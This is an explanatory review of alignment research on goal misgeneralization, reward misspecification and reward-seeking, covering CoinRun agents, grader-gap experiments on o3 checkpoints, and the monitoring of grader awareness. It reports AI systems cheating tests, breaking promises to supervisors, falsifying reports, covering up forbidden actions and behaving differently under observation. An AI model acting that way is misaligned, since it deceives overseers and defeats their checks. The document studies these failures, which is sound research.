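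The researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have made safety a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. This would explain why even stories about bad behaviour sometimes helped.

The OpenAI experiment doesn't contradict the cheese experiment, because the OpenAI team omitted the second half of the method. Li and colleagues found that neither spec documents alone nor fine-tuning alone came close to the result of combining them. The OpenAI documents also described an AI's fictional choices and why it avoided the alternative, but they didn't teach a spec that later examples could demonstrate. It is harder to tell whether the benefits survive large amounts of training on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues report improvements in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, but the training of those models also changed in other ways.

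Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey wrote that his team at Anthropic, which studies how models work internally, had changed its priorities partly because of the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment.

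These incidents are a reason to interpret the low percentages narrowly, though they don't overturn any particular experiment. Most of the percentages come from fictional dilemmas in which an AI can protect itself or its goal by doing something plainly wrong. A model could learn to recognise such dilemmas and refuse to do wrong in them without becoming more careful in a long technical task where nothing resembles blackmail.

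### Vague words or missing reasons

In the comparison of the three specs, bare rules did worst and both kinds of detail helped, which suggests that principles don't work because they are vague. The short principle of 2023 probably worked because the model already had a usable concept of what is good for humanity and could apply it to unlisted cases. Reasons can also cover unlisted cases, and they give developers some control over which concept the model applies.

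The cheese experiment is the best evidence that explanations supply information that examples leave out. The same examples fit either value, and the model adopted whichever one the documents supported, so a mistaken or biased explanation could presumably affect its behaviour as widely as a good one.

Reasons may also fail if they conflict with the rest of a model's training. *Broadening the training set for alignment* recommends training models directly on high-stakes decisions, including how to respond to arguments for changing their goals, because good behaviour in small tasks doesn't determine how a model will make those decisions. But it also describes a hypothetical system that developers first train to seek power ruthlessly and then train to conclude that it is a helpful assistant who would never do so. A system capable of reasoning well might decide that this conclusion is false.

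There are signs that a model can learn principles without fully adopting them. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, models trained on the constitution documents gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

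## When the learned goal comes apart from the intended one

A system that takes actions can competently pursue the wrong goal if the values it follows differ from the ones it can describe.

In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In reward misspecification, the designers reward something other than what they intended. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the two by the system's score on its training reward, which is high when the behaviour comes from a misspecified reward and low when the system has misgeneralized.

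Misspecification and goal misgeneralization could both arise when a farmer trains a drone to photograph cows by ticking the pictures that show one. If the farmer is in a hurry and ticks any large brown animal, the drone may learn to photograph horses and keep getting ticks for them, which is misspecification. A careful farmer may tick only cows, but if those cows always stand on grass, the drone may learn to photograph grass instead. On a farm by the sea, it might then fly skilfully past cows on the sand to photograph an empty lawn. This is goal misgeneralization, because the farmer would not tick that picture.

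The distinction between misgeneralization and reward misspecification is less clear when the reward comes from a trained model. The feeding robot's reward model misgeneralized from correct comparisons, so its scores were a misspecified reward for the policy trained on them.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning, using small networks that played arcade-style games. In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generated the levels, so they varied widely, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test, the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end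 of the level.

When the team placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, this failure became much rarer, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. The levels had already varied in other ways, but that hadn't helped because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

Agents in two other games failed in similar ways. A mouse that had always found its cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. It still did so when the cheese's position had varied within a small region around the corner during training, and stopped only when that region was quite large. In Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good plan. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out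 of its way to collect keys it couldn't use. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

It is harder to work out exactly which goal an agent has learned. To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, the team made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates when the agent was touching the wall. The policy and the critic had learned different goals from the same reward, so talking about *the* goal of a trained system can be misleading.

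Goal misgeneralization can occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues tested Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, on sums such as *x* + *y* − 3. The prompt contained ten example dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns, in which the model asked a user for the unknown values and then gave the answer. Gopher handled one or three unknowns correctly, but given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, which covered this case even though the examples didn't. Gopher's behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

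Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a case where a model can do the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning, but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. Gopher meets the first condition because it could add 6 and 2. The definition doesn't require a model to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

### Training where the regret is highest

Moving the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels helped because it made running right a worse policy. But if such levels are rare enough, ordinary training puts little pressure on the agent to correct the mistake. Suppose a mouse receives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner receives, on average, only 0.01 less reward per maze than one that always reaches the cheese.

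Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove a formal version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They call a situation distinguishing if a policy that is perfect for the proxy goal can fall more than some amount *C* short of the best possible reward for the true goal. Let *α* be the share of distinguishing situations in training and *β* their share in deployment, with total rewards between 0 and 1. If training stops within *ε* of the best possible average reward, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, then at least one policy that training could produce is perfect for the proxy goal and falls more than *βC* short on the true goal, on average, in deployment. The theorem does not establish whether training will produce that policy, which depends on the network's inductive bias.

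Their remedy uses regret, defined as

regret = best achievable reward in a situation − the policy's reward there.

Minimax regret training uses a second program, the adversary, to choose the mixture of situations in which the policy's average regret is highest, and trains the policy to reduce that regret. For the mouse that always goes to the corner, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The average loss would rise from 0.01 to 1, and the mouse would have to learn to go to the cheese to reduce it.

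If the policy can see which maze it is in, a single policy can have zero regret in all of them. If training gets within *ε* of this ideal, regret is at most *ε* on the worst mixture of mazes the adversary could choose. The adversary could also have chosen the mixture in use, so regret there is at most *ε* too, however rare its situations were at first.

The minimax regret guarantee assumes that training can reach the situations that distinguish the intended goal from the learned one, and that the reward is correct in them. Loose supervision often violates the second assumption. If a person approves of a robot hand that only appears to hold an object, the measured regret of that trick is zero. The adversary then won't select situations that expose the trick, and training won't correct it.

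Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three simple grid worlds, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

| Grid world | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in a corner | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

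In the corner world, every regret-based method the team tried worked at a share of 1 per cent. The most advanced method, which also edited levels to make similar ones, worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested. But it needed the exact regret, which the team computed with an algorithm that solved each level, and such an algorithm won't exist for most real tasks.

A more practical estimate replaces the best achievable reward with the highest reward the agent has earned on that level. In the world with keys and chests, the agent seldom did well by chance when chests were scarce, so the estimate stayed low and the adversary passed over the levels that mattered. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. All the methods also failed when training contained no levels that distinguished the intended goal from the learned one, unless the edits could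 create some.

### Selecting a policy without changing it

Reinforcement learning can also select among behaviours a model already has without changing them. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, fine-tuned on 1,500 answers to multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". In half of the answers, a character called Alice answers the A questions correctly and refuses the B questions. In the other half, Bob does the reverse. The fine-tuned model answered as each character about half the time.

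The team then applied reinforcement learning to A questions only, rewarding correct answers. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Training on B instead made the model answer as Bob and ruined its performance on A.

Their mathematical model treats the network as a mixture of fixed policies and lets training change only the weights. Each weight *w* is proportional to exp(*η*), and training changes *η* at the rate

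*w* × (the policy's average reward − the whole mixture's average reward).

Training eliminates policies that earn less than the best reward. If several policies tie for the best reward, the one with the largest weight gains weight fastest, so its lead grows.

This can work against the intended behaviour. Suppose a policy that answers every question starts with 10 per cent of the weight, one that answers only questions with the training label has 30 per cent, and policies that never earn a reward have the rest. Both answering policies get full reward in training, so the training data gives no reason to prefer either. Yet by the time the unrewarded policies have shrunk to 1 per cent, the label-dependent policy has about 95 per cent of the weight and the general one about 4 per cent.

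In a further experiment, the labels were years. Three policies answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones, and the model mostly followed the 2024 policy at first. After training on 2025 questions, it followed the 2025 policy in 81 per cent of its answers, and after further training on 2026 questions, it followed the 2026 policy in 96 per cent. Its accuracy on 2027 questions was zero throughout. A developer who kept updating such a model on recent tasks would see it improve each time, but it would still fail on the next year's tasks.

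The team designed this failure in advance, since none of the three policies answered questions from 2027. But the experiment also showed that reinforcement learning selected from the available policies and didn't produce a better one, even though the model could answer the questions. The Alice and Bob result also held in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when two different sets of questions replaced the artificial labels. The experiment doesn't estimate how often ordinary training produces policies like these.

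### When the grader is the shortcut

Moving the coins worked because it penalised a shortcut, as did the varied media that taught CLIP models to recognise drawings. But one feature, whether the grader will approve, predicts the reward in every training environment. The grader is whatever assigns the reward, such as a person, a reward model or a program that runs tests.

The rule "do what the grader rewards" is another form of the captioner rule from the cow photographs. A model that follows it loses no reward on new tasks or with new graders, as long as it can work out what each grader wants. Tie training doesn't help, because the grader favours neither answer in a tie. The model does lose reward when it guesses wrongly about the grader, but this teaches it to guess better. A model trained on ratings could already learn to predict the judge instead of learning human values, and an agent can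 go further by acting on its predictions.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this behaviour reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's actions change when its beliefs about the grader change. By this definition, a model that happens to find a way to cheat a test and repeats it out of habit isn't reward-seeking, while a reward-seeking model might never cheat if it expects the grader to notice.

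Stating the grader's preference in a prompt is an unreliable test, because a capable model may suspect a trap and adjust its behavior. So the team changed the models' beliefs by training them further on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks. One set of documents described what OpenAI's automatic graders reward. A matching set described what the user community wants, what OpenAI's leadership wants, or what a fictional European law requires.

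They used harmless features of computer code, such as single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model learned that graders prefer double quotes and users prefer single ones, and another copy learned the opposite. The measure is

grader gap = rate of double quotes when graders want them and users don't − rate of double quotes when users want them and graders don't.

If a model uses double quotes 80 per cent of the time in the first case and 30 per cent in the second, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. If it has a general tendency to use double quotes and does so 80 per cent of the time in both, the gap is zero. The test needs the opposing preference because when the team taught models only one party's preference, the models often generalised it to everyone else, and the results couldn't show whose preference they were following.

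To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for every copy. On the three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please the user still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers blame weak training of that copy, which is plausible, but the result makes small gaps hard to interpret.

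### From early to late in one training run

The main experiment in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* used four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. It used 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint and 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with the user, the leadership or European law. Gaps between those other parties changed much less, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more obedient to anyone mentioned in the documents.

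The team then tested honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but couldn't finish the task without it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded task completion while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in points |
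|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint had broken the promise close to 87 per cent of the time before it saw any of these documents, so the documents didn't teach it to be dishonest. They did make it honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though its developers supposedly wanted it to finish the task. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report.

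The trend was less consistent than the averages suggest. It was clear on short programming tasks and the promise test, but mixed on two of the other main sets of tasks. On separate tests meant to elicit reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints both took actions aimed at the grader about 40 per cent of the time. The researchers distrust this kind of test because it puts the clues in the prompt, but the result is still a reason not to read the table as showing a fivefold rise in reward-seeking generally.

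Training models to cheat also widened the grader gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models to exploit flaws in coding tests. On one coding feature, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, whose cheating Redwood had judged to be weaker.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, forum user vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. vigji did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course, and Olmo's training differs from o3's, so it doesn't refute the original result, but it does make it harder to argue that any reinforcement learning of this kind will produce reward-seekers.

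### Can variety make it worse?

More varied training might even encourage reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. The researchers tested the framework on several reinforcement learning setups.

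Suppose, as an invented example, that training makes 10,000 updates, spread evenly over *N* environments. Only 10,000/*N* of them can strengthen a trick that works in a single environment. Working out what the grader checks is useful in every environment, so all 10,000 updates can strengthen it, but suppose each does so only 1/200 as much. It then becomes stronger than the local tricks only when there are more than 200 environments.

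*Physics of RL*, a forum post, reaches the same prediction with a simpler model. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting tendency multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor, so the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that reward-seeking transfers between environments and the alternatives don't. Arithmetic transfers very well, and so does trying to do what the user wants. The argument explains why training favours general strategies over tricks that work in only one environment, but not which general strategy it favours. If graders never made mistakes, serving the user and pleasing the grader would earn the same reward, and the outcome would depend on which the model already tended towards.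 Each grading mistake that the model can predict gives an advantage to pleasing the grader. Better grading should therefore help even where more variety doesn't, although it can only remove the pressure towards reward-seeking, not penalise reward-seeking itself.

Developers might try to penalise a model for following the grader instead of the user by using decoys, such as a file that looks like a grading script but has no effect on the reward. A model that followed the decoy instead of the user would lose reward. But this training could also teach the model to recognise decoys, and it would go on following the real grader.

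### From photographs to actions

Much of the research on image classifiers carries over to agents. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent chose the gem in 89 per cent of the clear cases. Colour and shape had predicted the reward equally well in training, so the preference for colour seems to reflect a difference in availability. Whether it is a failure depends on which feature the designers intended. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examined more than 100 training sequences and 250 new environments, and also found that salient features drive how agents generalise.

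An agent's actions affect the situations it meets later, unlike a classifier's labels. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields offered protection but earned no reward. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were around for nearly the whole time, so picking up shields was sensible. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, which put it in an unfamiliar situation, and it kept collecting shields instead of apples. Training on games of 100 steps fixed the problem because they included periods without monsters.

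Another of their agents earned reward for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly everything and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out permanently, so more feedback could not undo the mistake the way it can correct a classifier.

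Optimisation also makes rare errors common. Suppose that one plan in a thousand looks excellent by the learned goal but is terrible by the intended one. The learned goal would be 99.9 per cent accurate on a held-out test of random plans. But an agent that considers a thousand independent plans and takes the best-looking one has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of these terrible plans, and will then choose one. The reaching arm that spun far faster than in any training run exploited an error of this kind in its reward model.

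An agent with the wrong goal can also do worse than one with no skill. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it and received repeated penalties that it would have avoided by standing still, even though it could observe its own negative rewards.

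### What present systems are evidence of

Those who are worried can point to behaviour in current models. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes AIs that routinely write the expected test results into their code, train on test data or play down problems to score well. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same setup. They also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, including ones where the model never mentioned grading. A model needs this awareness to be a reward-seeker, but it can be aware of a grader without obeying it.

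The greater worry is that pleasing the grader gives a model no guidance when there is no grader, or when the grader can't tell good work from bad. A model that pleases graders only to protect some other goal would have no reason to continue once they could no longer affect it. Redwood Research argues that motives like these could cause people to lose control of AI in several ways, though it calls its analysis speculative.

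The opposing argument is that the clearest failures arose under conditions that favored them. Langosco and colleagues kept the coin in one place during training, Barzdukas and colleagues wrote the refusals into their model, and the o3 checkpoints had no safety training, a state in which developers don't release models. Game-playing agents also start with no concept of what a coin is for, whereas a language model has trained on a great deal of text about what people want from an assistant and may need only a weak signal to select that concept. Most of the cheating in current models is fairly crude, and testers catch enough of it to report rates. Even a model that consistently seeks reward might pose limited danger if it seeks only a high score on its current task and behaves in use much as it did in training.

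Good behaviour under observation is weaker evidence against reward-seeking than it seems. If a model with the intended goal passes a safety test 99 per cent of the time and a reward-seeker passes 98 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the intended goal by only 1.01. Many passes on similar tests won't add much if a reward-seeker passes them all for the same reason. But someone could use this reasoning to dismiss any amount of good behaviour, so anyone who suspects a particular model of reward-seeking needs evidence from a test that could have counted against that suspicion.

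The grader gap is evidence of that kind, and so far it varies widely between models. When models chose between two ways of writing a list in code, the gap averaged 33 points for gpt-oss-120b as released and 2 points for Kimi K2.5. A preference about code style is very different from a plan to deceive anyone, but the o3 checkpoint that came to follow the grader on quotation marks also came to follow it on promises.
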